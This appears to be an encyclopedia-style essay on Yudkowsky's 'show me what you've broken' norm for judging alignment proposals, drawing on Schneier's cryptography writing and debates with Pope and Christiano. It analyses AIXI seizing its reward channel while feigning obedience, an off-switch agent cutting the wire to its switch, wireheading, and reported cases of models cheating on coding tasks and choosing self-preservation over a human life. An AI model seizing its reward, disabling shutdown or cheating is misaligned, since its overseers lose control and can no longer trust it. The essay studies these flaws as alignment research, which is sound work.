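# "Show me what you've broken": Yudkowsky's norm for alignment proposals

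## What the page says and where the phrase comes from

"Show me what you've broken" is a norm for deciding how much to trust a new proposal in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what their makers intend, or at least not harm them. Under this norm, people should show their competence by exposing flaws in existing proposals before they ask anyone to trust their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, wrote the norm down for AI in the mid-2010s. He took the phrase from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on computer security.

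Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Show me what you've broken* is only a few sentences long. It points to a longer Arbital page, *AI safety mindset*, and includes two quotations from Schneier. Its one piece of advice is that anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in computer security, cryptography or alignment theory should first think about exposing "technically demonstrable flaws in existing solutions", rather than about solving entire problems alone.

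Yudkowsky asks for less here than the title suggests. The word "first" sets an order, so a newcomer is free to propose things later. He doesn't forbid anyone to publish a proposal. From here on, a "break" means a flaw in a proposal that its finder has shown in a way other researchers can check. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many breaks would be enough or who would count them. The demanding words are "technically demonstrable", because a general feeling that a scheme won't work does not meet that standard. Even so, one reader doubted in the comments that the advice fits modern cryptography, let alone alignment.

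Two stronger demands appear only on the longer Arbital page. There Yudkowsky tells researchers to break their own ideas too, rather than wait for outsiders to do it. He also says that when someone claims to be an expert in AI safety, listeners should ask what structural flaws that person has found in proposed solutions. This is closer to a test, but only of a claim to expertise, and it doesn't restrict who may speak.

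The short page has no date, and neither does its copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much writing on alignment appears. The page was first published on Arbital, an explanatory website that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. They abandoned it in 2017, and the LessWrong team and MIRI moved its public content to the forum in February 2025, according to LessWrong's *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. "AI safety mindset" is first in the team's list of recommended pages. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, by the same team, dates Arbital's alignment writing to about 2015–2017, and one online bibliography lists the longer page as Yudkowsky (2017), *AI safety mindset*. The short page is probably from the same period, but nothing on it shows the exact year.

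### Schneier's law

The idea behind the phrase is much older than AI research. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, remarked in 1864 that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering feels sure he can construct a cipher that nobody else can read. David Kahn's history *The Codebreakers* called this belief one of the false ideas that have most firmly gripped intelligent people. Schneier collected both remarks in his 2011 blog post *Schneier's Law*, alongside his own remark that anyone can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break". The writer Cory Doctorow had named this Schneier's law in 2004.

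Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme in college in the early 1970s that added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message. He believed no government could crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. Zimmermann also recalled that Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, told him he would never trust an encryption algorithm from someone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes. The demand for a record of breaking codes was thus a working rule among professionals, not Schneier's invention. Schneier says that when he started writing his textbook *Applied Cryptography*, he had already heard the maxim that only people who had spent years analysing existing designs made good designers.

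Schneier (1998) turned the maxim into career advice in "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", published in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He was receiving about two new ciphers from amateurs every week, and the few people able to judge them were busy. They looked at algorithms that came from respected cryptographers, were used in large public systems such as mobile phones, or had been published. An unknown designer could not easily get a cipher published, but most conferences would accept an unknown's attack on somebody else's cipher. Schneier therefore told amateurs to practise on ciphers that others had already broken, without looking at the answers, then to break several new ones and publish the results before designing their own. He granted that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers, but argued that nobody had time to find out which ones were strong.

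The memo also gives a reason besides rationing attention. Schneier's team had spent more than 1,000 hours analysing its own cipher, Twofish, by attacking simplified versions and studying modifications. He thought Twofish's strength lay in that analysis, since anyone could have come up with a similar design. He also thought the team could not have done the analysis, or trusted it, without having already broken many other ciphers.

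The wording that Yudkowsky quotes comes from eight years later, in Schneier's (2006) *Are Security Certifications Valuable?*, which discusses professional certificates and uses the phrase almost in passing. Schneier wrote that when someone hands you a system and says it is secure, you should first ask "Who the hell are you?" and then demand to see what the person has broken. The Arbital page leaves out the question and joins the sentences before and after it. This changes the setting a little, because Schneier's speaker was a sceptical customer facing a claim of security, while the Arbital page offers the words as guidance for a person who wants to look competent. The 1998 memo would have been the closer source for that guidance. Schneier also applied this demand only to people who design and evaluate security systems. He thought certificates were perfectly adequate for most jobs in network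 security, where an organisation needs a practitioner and not a researcher.

By his 2011 account, people make a cipher that they can't break, and then treat their own failure as evidence that nobody can. He sees the mistake in that inference, not in a belief that they can make an unbreakable cipher.

To see why that is poor evidence, suppose, with made-up numbers, that one amateur cipher in a hundred is secure, and that an amateur who attacks his own weak cipher fails to break it 99 times out of 100. After he fails, the chance that his cipher is secure is still about 1%. If the designer is instead someone who would break nine weak ciphers out of ten, a failed attack raises the chance to about 9%. A record of breaking ciphers therefore makes a designer's failure to break his own more informative, but still not sufficient, at least where most designs are bad. Accordingly, in 1998 Schneier wanted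 years of analysis by the best cryptographers before he would call an algorithm strong.

The same reasoning explains why Schneier, in a note added to the 2011 post, called the designer's credentials an essential part of evaluating a system. Credentials matter because the designer's "I couldn't break it" is often the only evidence available. They matter much less for a system like RSA, the public-key cipher, which other people had been attacking for twenty years by the late 1990s.

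People who ship products make the mistake too. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) reported an attack on the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a standard for electricity networks. The protocol's designers had used a home-made method for authenticating messages. The cryptographers Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves recovered the secret key with 13 queries to the system, and a refined version of their attack needed four. Because the protocol derived its encryption key from that key, they could read messages as well as forge them.

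### The client and the forty hours

The best illustration of the law is a story in which somebody does test the cipher. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client who badly wanted his own encryption algorithm. He had no training in cryptography and had never analysed anyone else's algorithm. He said he was a designer, not an analyst, so he hired Counterpane, Schneier's consulting firm, to analyse his algorithm for him.

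Counterpane broke the algorithm in a day. The client repaired it, and Counterpane broke the second version in two days. He repaired it again, and they broke the third version too. They could not break the fourth in the 40 hours that the contract covered. The client left happy, believing the algorithm was secure.

Schneier thought the client was "in a way" worse off than at the start. The first version had an obvious flaw, and the client had no analysis to show buyers who asked about security. Any competent cryptographer who looked at it would have broken it quickly, and then everyone would have known. The fourth version came with a written report that professionals had failed to break it in 40 hours. A cryptographer who gave it a few days would probably find nothing either, and unless the algorithm went into something prominent, such as a mobile phone network or a Microsoft product, perhaps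 nobody would ever look harder. Someone with more time could still break it. The cipher had presumably improved with each repair, but the client's grounds for confidence had grown much faster than the cipher's security, because each repair fixed only the flaw Counterpane had just found.

Schneier compares this to an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day, the second after three days, and the third after two weeks, in its first rainstorm. Few people would drive over the fourth, even though it has stood for a month and survived two storms.

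He wrote that most good cryptographic systems became good through repeated breaking and fixing. His example was IPSec, an internet security protocol that a committee developed in public while many people proposed, broke and modified its parts. The client lacked review on that scale. A review of ordinary length, even by competent people, can prove that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, whereas DES, then the standard cipher, had received hundreds of thousands of hours of attack.

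### The security mindset and its move into AI

The other quotation on Yudkowsky's page comes from Schneier (2008), *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, which says that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. Schneier's standard example is SmartWater, a liquid for marking property. Each bottle contains a unique code that the maker assigns to one household, so that the police can trace stolen goods to their owner. When Schneier learned that he was meant to paint it on his own valuables, he replied that a better idea would be to paint it on someone else's, "and then call the police".

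The joke depends on the hidden assumption that only owners apply the liquid. The code proves that an object carries liquid from a certain household's bottle, but nothing in the product stops people from putting it on things they don't own. Someone who asks how to abuse SmartWater notices this almost at once, but could miss it for a long time by asking only how it works. Schneier suspected that this way of looking at things is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, so he was curious about a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had handed over her car after she gave only a surname.

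In *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013), MIRI applied the idea to AI, complaining that people writing on AI safety and ethics kept asking how a solution would work when they should have asked how it would fail. Its example starts with a harmless-sounding proposal to build an AI that only makes predictions and gives people only written answers that it expects to achieve their stated goal. Viliam Bur imagined asking this AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI falsely answers that the patient will soon die whatever happens, because it predicts that the patient will then choose suicide. That would end the disease at no cost while meeting every condition in the proposal. MIRI said it looked for this habit of asking how a proposal could fail in the researchers it hired, but added that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical of results that might help.

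Yudkowsky's longer Arbital page gives the fuller argument for the transfer. He starts from a difference between engineering and security, which he states in a form borrowed loosely from mathematical logic. A bridge builder needs to find a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs to find one that withstands every attack the enemy can think of. Having to withstand every attack makes success harder to achieve and to recognise, because a run of failed attacks never shows that the next one will fail.

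In computer security the attacks come from people. An AI system may have no enemy, and it won't be one itself if its makers do their job, so Yudkowsky needs other grounds for presuming that a design fails. He offers three, one of which is that a powerful AI will search very hard for whatever scores best by its own criterion. Predicting that a given goal will lead the AI to cure diseases means claiming that nothing else it could do would score higher, which is again a claim about every option. Such a search turns up options that a hopeful designer overlooks, like Bur's lying doctor.

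A commenter on the longer page accepted part of this, finding it sensible to assume that a maximiser might maximise really well. The commenter thought it far more speculative to assume that any impressive feat of machine training might produce a malicious superintelligence, and found no defence of that assumption on the page. The reply cited evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who mostly want other things. One example is weak support for so broad a claim. The argument from strong optimisation doesn't need that claim, though, as long as the AI really does optimise a criterion that somebody chose.

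Yudkowsky next argues that because most earlier attempts at AI safety turned out not to be complete solutions, the next one probably isn't either. This is weak on its own, because people failed repeatedly at every problem they eventually solved. He adds that there are fundamental reasons to expect no easy answers to important parts of the problem, and the argument depends heavily on this claim. His last reason is that nobody has built an AI smarter than humans before, whereas bridge builders can learn from an enormous number of earlier bridges. People could spend years publicly breaking and fixing IPSec because a broken draft did little harm. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to have that chance with AI, so he wants people to find the flaws before anyone builds the system.

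He bases his advice about one's own ideas on this presumption. People tend to pick a conclusion and then look for arguments that support it. If most proposals fail, researchers who set out to argue that a proposal fails will be right more often than those who set out to defend it. Researchers who leave the attacking to others are in much the same position as Schneier's client, who paid for four rounds of analysis and still could not have broken a cipher himself.

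## What counts as breaking an alignment proposal

The longer Arbital page also sets a standard for the structural flaws that a claimed expert should have found. A structural flaw lies in what the design asks for, so better programming wouldn't remove it. Yudkowsky wants the expert to show the ability to find such flaws in a "crisp domain where the flaw is decisively demonstrable and not just verbally arguable". A proposal is crisp if it is stated exactly enough that people can derive its consequences and agree on them.

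Yudkowsky wants exact statements mainly because arguments about vague ones are hard to settle. The critic says the scheme would do something terrible, the proposer answers that he didn't mean that, and soon they are just saying "Does not!" and "Does too!" If the proposal is a formula, both can work out what it implies. He also borrows a reason from cryptography, where adding parts to a cipher often makes it easier to break. The German Enigma machine had a reflector added that sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the letters more, but it also meant that no letter ever came out as itself, which was extremely useful to codebreakers.

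A proposal can be crisp without much mathematics. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI with the goal of improving the compression of its sensory data would do science and make art. Finding a law of nature lets an observer describe its observations more briefly, but Yudkowsky answers that the AI could score far higher by building devices that emit long encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The stream looks like incompressible noise until the key arrives, and then it can be compressed to almost nothing. Anyone who understands the goal can check this argument.

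Yudkowsky accepts verbal criticism. He grants that when a proposal is vague, even the most competent researcher may be unable to state its flaw formally, but he still expects critics to make arguments that other researchers can follow. This gives proposers an incentive to stay vague, because nobody can decisively break a proposal that is never stated exactly. The critic's best response is probably to ask for a version precise enough to break.

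MIRI had an exercise for this, which Yudkowsky calls a standard initiation ritual. A new researcher wrote a short program that would do something useful, and hard enough to count as AI, on a "hypercomputer", an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power. Anyone who couldn't think of one wrote a program that would destroy the world instead. The senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do. Because slow hardware couldn't explain a failure, the argument stayed on what the program was written to do, which often differed from what its author intended.

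### AIXI and the reward channel

Yudkowsky's main example of a break concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for such a machine. It is a mathematical definition of a generally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. The agent receives observations and a number called the reward, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. To form its expectations, it considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the reward signal and train the agent by rewarding actions they liked.

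Nick Hay, a student who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking the signal away from them. The derivation is short. AIXI ranks plans by

V(plan) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where each r is the reward at one step and T is the last step. The programmers' wishes appear nowhere in this sum. They matter only because, for the time being, they affect the numbers.

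Suppose the reward can't exceed 1 per step, 1,000 steps remain, and an obedient AIXI would average 0.8 per step because its makers sometimes disapprove of its actions. Obedience is then worth 800. If seizing the reward channel takes 50 steps without reward, and AIXI then gives itself 1 at every remaining step, seizing it is worth 950. Even if a failed attempt would bring no reward, AIXI prefers to try once its chance of success is above 800/950, or about 84%. Below that, it keeps pleasing the programmers, who would see only an obedient machine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly concludes that the system may behave as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment.

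AIXI would also want to keep the channel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a reward-maximising AI needs electricity and replacement parts for its computer, so it has reason to control its surroundings, possibly including much of the economy. This step is less decisive because the formula determines only what AIXI prefers. Whether AIXI could seize the channel, and whether anyone would die as a result, depends on facts about the world that aren't in the formula. Yudkowsky's own version, in which AIXI builds nanotechnology and takes over the universe, depends on many such facts.

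The first step did win agreement from the person best placed to resist it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that agents trained by reward have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. They proposed an agent that instead uses the reward signal to learn a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper.

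This kind of tampering is usually called "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from cases where the reward measures the wrong thing. Those cases need a better measure, whereas fixing wireheading requires a system that can't get control of its reward signal. A critic who finds the structural flaw therefore also tells the designer what kind of repair to look for.

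Formal notation doesn't by itself make an argument decisive. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box, since it gives a constant reward of 1 and the agent can expect less without it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Readers can watch the flaw in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents that includes an example of wireheading.

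### Utility indifference and the off switch

The other break Yudkowsky mentions is of a safety scheme whose own supporters found the flaw. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

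*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) works out a version with an off switch. The agent should pursue its normal task until somebody presses the switch, then shut down. The obvious approach is to give it one score for the task and another for shutting down. But if shutting down scores lower than the task, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If it scores higher, the agent has a reason to get the switch pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

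So they added a compensating term. Let N(a) be the value the agent can expect from its normal task after action *a* if nobody presses the switch, and let S(a) be the shutdown score it can expect if somebody does. The compensation is

f(a) = N(a) − S(a).

After a press the agent can expect S(a) + f(a), which equals N(a), the same value it would have expected without the press. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent has two desirable properties. It shuts down when someone presses the switch, because f depends only on its earlier actions, which it can no longer change. It also won't give up any value, measured by its normal task, to make a press more or less likely.

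The problem arises from what the agent does before anyone presses the switch. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery, which it could design to halt when somebody presses the switch. In a simpler version, a wire runs from the switch to the machines. The task is worth 10, minus 0.1 if the agent keeps the wire. The shutdown score is 5 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't.

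| | Keeps the wire | Cuts the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses, N | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses, S | 5 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f = N − S | 4.9 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses, S + f | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent cuts the wire because it gets 10 without it and 9.9 with it, whether or not anyone presses the switch. A harsher penalty for runaway machines wouldn't help, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. Reducing the 0.1 loss from keeping the wire wouldn't help either, unless the loss fell to zero. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code or builds a successor.

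They used a coin toss to show another flaw. Say the task is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so an agent that just watches expects 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its own switch on tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only on heads, so N for this plan is 10, and the agent also gets 10 on tails through the compensation. It now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm. In effect, the agent acts as if committing to press the switch after bad news could prevent the bad news.

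Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The wire problem looked harder to them, since the compensation itself causes it. Their proof covers only this formula, not every possible kind of indifference. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids the wire problem, but that its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. They suspected, but did not prove, that no simple combination of the two scores would work. Even with these limits, the paper is close to what Yudkowsky asks for. All four authors wanted an agent that accepts correction, one of them had invented the technique, and they published its failure in a form that readers can check by hand.

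### Flaws that somebody argued but did not show

Most worries about AI aren't backed by a theorem. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc (2023) recommended that alignment researchers handle such cases with a rule from computer security. POC stands for "proof of concept", and GTFO tells anyone without one to leave. Under this rule, a critic gets no credit for arguing that a flaw exists, however convincingly, until somebody has made the attack work, ideally on a deployed product and at least on a toy program.

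lc, who writes under that name on LessWrong, thinks unproven alarms earn credit too cheaply. Nobody notices the company that hackers didn't break into. People remember a warning that came true and forget one that didn't, so it pays to list everything that could go wrong. Plausible attacks are also easy to invent, and most of them fail on small details that the defenders had already thought about.

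The essay illustrates this with an imagined conversation about fingerd, an early network program. A partygoer who has heard about memory overflows warns its developer, and the two settle on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked the way they imagined. In a second version, the developer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with a working attack on a sample program. The two can now choose a defence that fits the attack. A cleverer attack gets through later in lc's story, but they have learned something true about the flaw.

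Yudkowsky's rule about exotic failures seems to imply the opposite. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, he says, NASA would fix it without asking how likely that was, because the crash shows that something is wrong with the design. He adds that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treats every crashing bug as a security flaw. OpenBSD's own description is a little milder. Its auditors look for ordinary bugs and fix them "even though exploitability is not proven", and some of those bugs have turned out months later to be exploitable. Mozilla's (2026) announcement of the security fixes in Firefox 152 included memory bugs that it only presumed someone could exploit with enough effort.

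These examples conflict with lc's essay less than they first seem to, because OpenBSD and Mozilla are deciding what to repair, while lc is deciding who deserves credit. In both projects, someone has also already found a real bug. The developers presume only that an attacker could exploit it, and they have a long history of similar attacks to go on. Alignment researchers have no such history to show which oddities lead to disaster. A commenter on the longer Arbital page also objected that chasing exotic flaws leaves researchers less time for ordinary defects that look fatal to some approaches to controlling AI, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run.

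The norm is about credit, so lc's rule is the more relevant of the two, but it is too strict if it always demands a working attack. Cryptographers held a conference on ciphers that could resist quantum computers in 2006, when the available demonstration was a quantum computer that had factored 15. They were right to take the threat seriously, because a mathematical argument had already shown that a large quantum computer could break ciphers then in use. The breaks of AIXI and of utility indifference also rely on mathematical arguments rather than working attacks. One later reviewer of lc's essay, who did not want to see a misaligned superintelligence built as a proof of concept, suggested a gentler rule that people without a demonstration should admit they are unsure.

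Quintin Pope has a more serious objection, which also applies to demonstrated flaws. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that breaking things works as a test in computer security because people can easily find out whether they have broken something, and roughly agree on what a break means. Alignment mostly lacks such easy checks and agreement. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness the basis of a more intelligent machine's values. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he doesn't accept that Yudkowsky broke it. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but Pope thinks realistic systems shaped by rewards in training don't simply seek more reward.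 If he is right, the AIXI break is sound but is much weaker evidence about the systems people actually build.

His other example did come with a demonstration. Some researchers worry about "optimization demons", patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in a search process such as network training. A LessWrong user built a small case in which gradient descent, the standard training method, produced one. It had 16 dimensions and looked nothing like ordinary training. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number to 1,000 and the demon disappeared, according to the LessWrong post *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*. The post counts this as weak evidence against the worry, though its author no longer endorses that version. The evidence does seem weak, since 1,000 dimensions is still tiny compared with a real network. The original demonstration met lc's minimum standard,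 a toy program, but left open whether the flaw matters.

Failures of full-sized models raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list several in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as signs of alien drives. Two of their examples are that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, regularly cheated on coding tasks, and that several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer that the behaviour is harmful but rare, and that cheating and self-preservation are thoroughly human. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before it. A commenter replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very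 capable, and that people dismiss the demonstrations researchers manage to build as toys. Another example of cheating wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides accept that Claude cheated and disagree about which theory would have predicted it.

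## Does a record of breaks show understanding?

The case for judging people by what they have broken rests on three assumptions. The first is that designers who find no flaw in their own proposal learn little from looking, unless they are good at finding flaws. The second is that alignment is enough like computer security for lessons from security to apply. The third is that people who find a flaw in one version of a proposal learn something about the whole approach, since otherwise their record is evidence only of a talent for spotting mistakes. Yudkowsky doesn't lay out the argument this way, but his critics have disputed different parts of it.

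### What "I found no flaw" is worth

The arithmetic about amateur ciphers applies to designers in general. Let s be the share of proposals that are sound, and d the share of flawed proposals that a given researcher would catch. If the researcher never condemns a sound proposal, then after a search that finds nothing,

P(sound) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of proposals are sound. A researcher who reviews 1,000 proposals and catches 10% of the flawed ones will pass all 50 sound proposals and 855 of the 950 flawed ones. When this researcher finds no flaw in a proposal, the chance that it is sound rises from 5% to only about 5.5%. A researcher who catches 90% of the flawed ones passes only 95 of them, so the chance rises to about 34%.

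Even then the proposal is probably flawed. If a second researcher of the same quality also finds no flaw, the chance that the proposal is sound rises to about 84%, provided the two don't tend to overlook the same flaws. If they overlook exactly the same flaws, the second search doesn't change the chance at all.

A record of breaks is a rough guide to d. It includes the flaws a person caught but not the ones they missed, which in alignment may stay unknown for a long time. It also depends on which proposals the person attacked. Someone who has broken ten careless proposals might catch 90% of careless flaws and almost no subtle ones.

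The chance that a proposal is sound also depends on how many proposals are sound to begin with. If half are, a proposal has a 53% chance of being sound when the weaker researcher finds no flaw in it, and a 91% chance when the stronger researcher finds none. People who think alignment is fairly easy therefore have less reason to worry about a proposal that only its designer has checked.

### Is alignment enough like security?

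The Arbital commenter who doubted the advice argued that with ciphers, "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for, so it matters a great deal who tried. In most other areas, including the rest of cryptography and alignment, the commenter thought that people can say much more than that. The reply was that breaking a widely used or well-studied system brings great prestige in computer security, and that both security and cryptography begin with understanding how to break things. The two were partly addressing different questions, since the commenter was describing the evidence a design can have and the reply was about how people in the field show competence.

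Lattice cryptography gives both of them some support. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and many cryptographic schemes meant to resist quantum computers rely on lattice problems that seem very hard. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is one of them. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition, where it was the only lattice scheme among nine candidates, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens it. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, did most of the research, while people chose the direction and checked the results. HAWK's reviewers had far more practice at breaking things than Schneier's client, but their failure to find this attack still wasn't strong evidence that HAWK was secure.

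Many lattice systems come with a security proof, so cryptographers can say more than "we couldn't break it". Such a proof usually shows that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a particular mathematical problem. But people believe that problem is hard largely because nobody has solved it.

Alignment proofs can mislead in a similar way. The utility-indifference agent provably had two desirable properties, but it would still cut the wire to the off switch.

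Pope rejects the comparison with security more generally. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, and that doubling a model's size without changing anything else often works fine. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. Pope concludes that machine learning is a strange field of its own, and that people should be wary of applying intuitions from other fields.

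Pope's argument about adversaries is more important. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Nobody is attacking the training process in this way. If a training method gives an AI decent values 99 times out of 100, Pope argues, using the method won't make it less reliable next time, so it is very close to a full solution. He accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but that possible future AI can't interfere with today's research to prevent it.

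*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 points about why Yudkowsky expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In it, he says he would accept a system that did one enormous protective task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he doesn't think any known method comes close to meeting that standard.

One commenter answered Pope that the real difference between ordinary software and security is whether the system is "thinking back", and that an AI will be. Pope agreed that this holds once somebody has created a misaligned AI, but not for the laws that govern training. The commenter accepted that too, and said they disagreed about how many of the possible choices of training data and rewards would produce a misaligned AI. If most would, developers need the security mindset while choosing, before any adversary exists, but they need it much less if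 most would turn out fine. That proportion is the starting share from the arithmetic above, and nobody can learn it from the comparison with security.

Pope also gives an example of critics who understood a field well and were wrong about it. Experts in classical learning theory could explain why very large neural networks ought to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but the networks worked. Yudkowsky made a smaller mistake of this kind when he assumed that GANs, a method for training AI to generate images, were too finicky to have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. A commenter accepted this as a point against Yudkowsky but had heard that many people tried similar ideas before Goodfellow and failed.

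The formula assumes a researcher who never condemns a sound proposal, but in these cases the learning theorists did, and they had theoretical reasons for it. Requiring that others be able to check a break reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a correct argument can still rely on assumptions that real systems don't meet.

### One version and the whole approach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) doubts that finding a real flaw in a proposal reveals as much as Yudkowsky thinks. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and wrote the post partly as a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees with much of it, including that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

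Christiano objects that an approach succeeds if some version of it works, and later researchers get to choose the details. A critic who breaks one version hasn't shown that every version fails. Christiano thinks critics should at least address the strongest existing version, then ask whether their objection will still be hard to overcome when people know more. He complains that Yudkowsky takes "there might be some way" very seriously when an AI is looking for a way to cause trouble, but not when human researchers are looking for a way to stop it.

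If, for example, an approach has 20 possible versions, each with an independent 5% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 64%. Breaking one of them lowers that to 62%. But real versions of an approach aren't independent, because they share ideas, and a flaw in a shared idea can ruin all of them. Knowing that a sound version probably exists is also little comfort to someone who has to choose one. *AGI Ruin* relies heavily on this last point, since Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure with a powerful system will be fatal.

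So we learn more about an approach from a break when the critic can say which part of the design causes it and why other versions would need that part. The AIXI break is a good example. Christiano himself writes that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that we'd be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He accepts that the whole class has this flaw, and is most hopeful about designs outside it, in which the reward function gets smarter along with the AI. We learn less from the HAWK attack, which badly weakened one scheme but, according to Anthropic, affected no system in actual use.

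It is harder to tell whether MIRI's off-switch work shows understanding. *AGI Ruin* reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, as part of an argument that this approach to alignment is unworkable. Christiano replies that society has spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve, so he considers its failure weak evidence. People who can't build a safe design shouldn't conclude that nobody can, just as amateurs who can't break their own cipher shouldn't conclude that it is unbreakable. Yudkowsky also argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, and his case against the approach has to rest mainly on that argument.

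### The list that nobody else wrote

Near its end, *AGI Ruin* makes the norm much more demanding. In point 39, Yudkowsky says he worked out these problems with "the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into them. He finds it hard to be hopeful about people who waited for a persuasive argument. He connects the ability to see such problems unprompted to the security mindset, and admits that he doesn't know how to teach it. In point 41, he says that reading the list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch, unprompted. He adds that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, and that noticing and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability. Point 43 describes a world that survives, where the key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of proposing solutions and leaving others to prove them wrong.

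Point 43 is close to what Yudkowsky had asked for on Arbital, and it's good advice whatever one thinks of the rest. Point 41 is a different kind of test, which nobody can pass any more because anyone who writes such a list after June 2022 could have read his. It also doesn't require crisp breaks, since most of his list consists of verbal arguments about systems that didn't exist.

Christiano thinks point 41 of *AGI Ruin* is wrong. He considers the list mostly rhetoric or teaching that reflects what Yudkowsky happens to find important, so other people's failure to write it shows little about them. He also says that others were already making more careful arguments, for example in ARC's report on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which came out about six months earlier. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones in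 *AGI Ruin*. About half overlap with Yudkowsky's, and he considers the others more important, if anything, because they concern realistic strategies.

The report is about getting an AI to tell people what it knows, even when they can't check. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about a building that it watches through cameras, and reward answers that human judges think are right. The AI could score well by reporting what is really happening, or by predicting what a human would say after watching the footage. The two strategies give the same answers whenever the judges see the truth, but they differ when the footage is misleading, which is when people most need an honest answer.

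Several of the ten difficulties are reasons why training may produce the wrong strategy. Judges make mistakes, and an AI that copies them will score better on those cases than an honest one. Even if the judges are never wrong, an AI that understands the world already contains a model of how people think, which it can easily reuse to predict their answers. If it has no such model, its picture of the world may be so alien that learning what a human would say is still simpler than translating that picture into human terms. In describing these difficulties, researchers at ARC found problems with the obvious repairs to their own plan, one after another, much as Yudkowsky wants.

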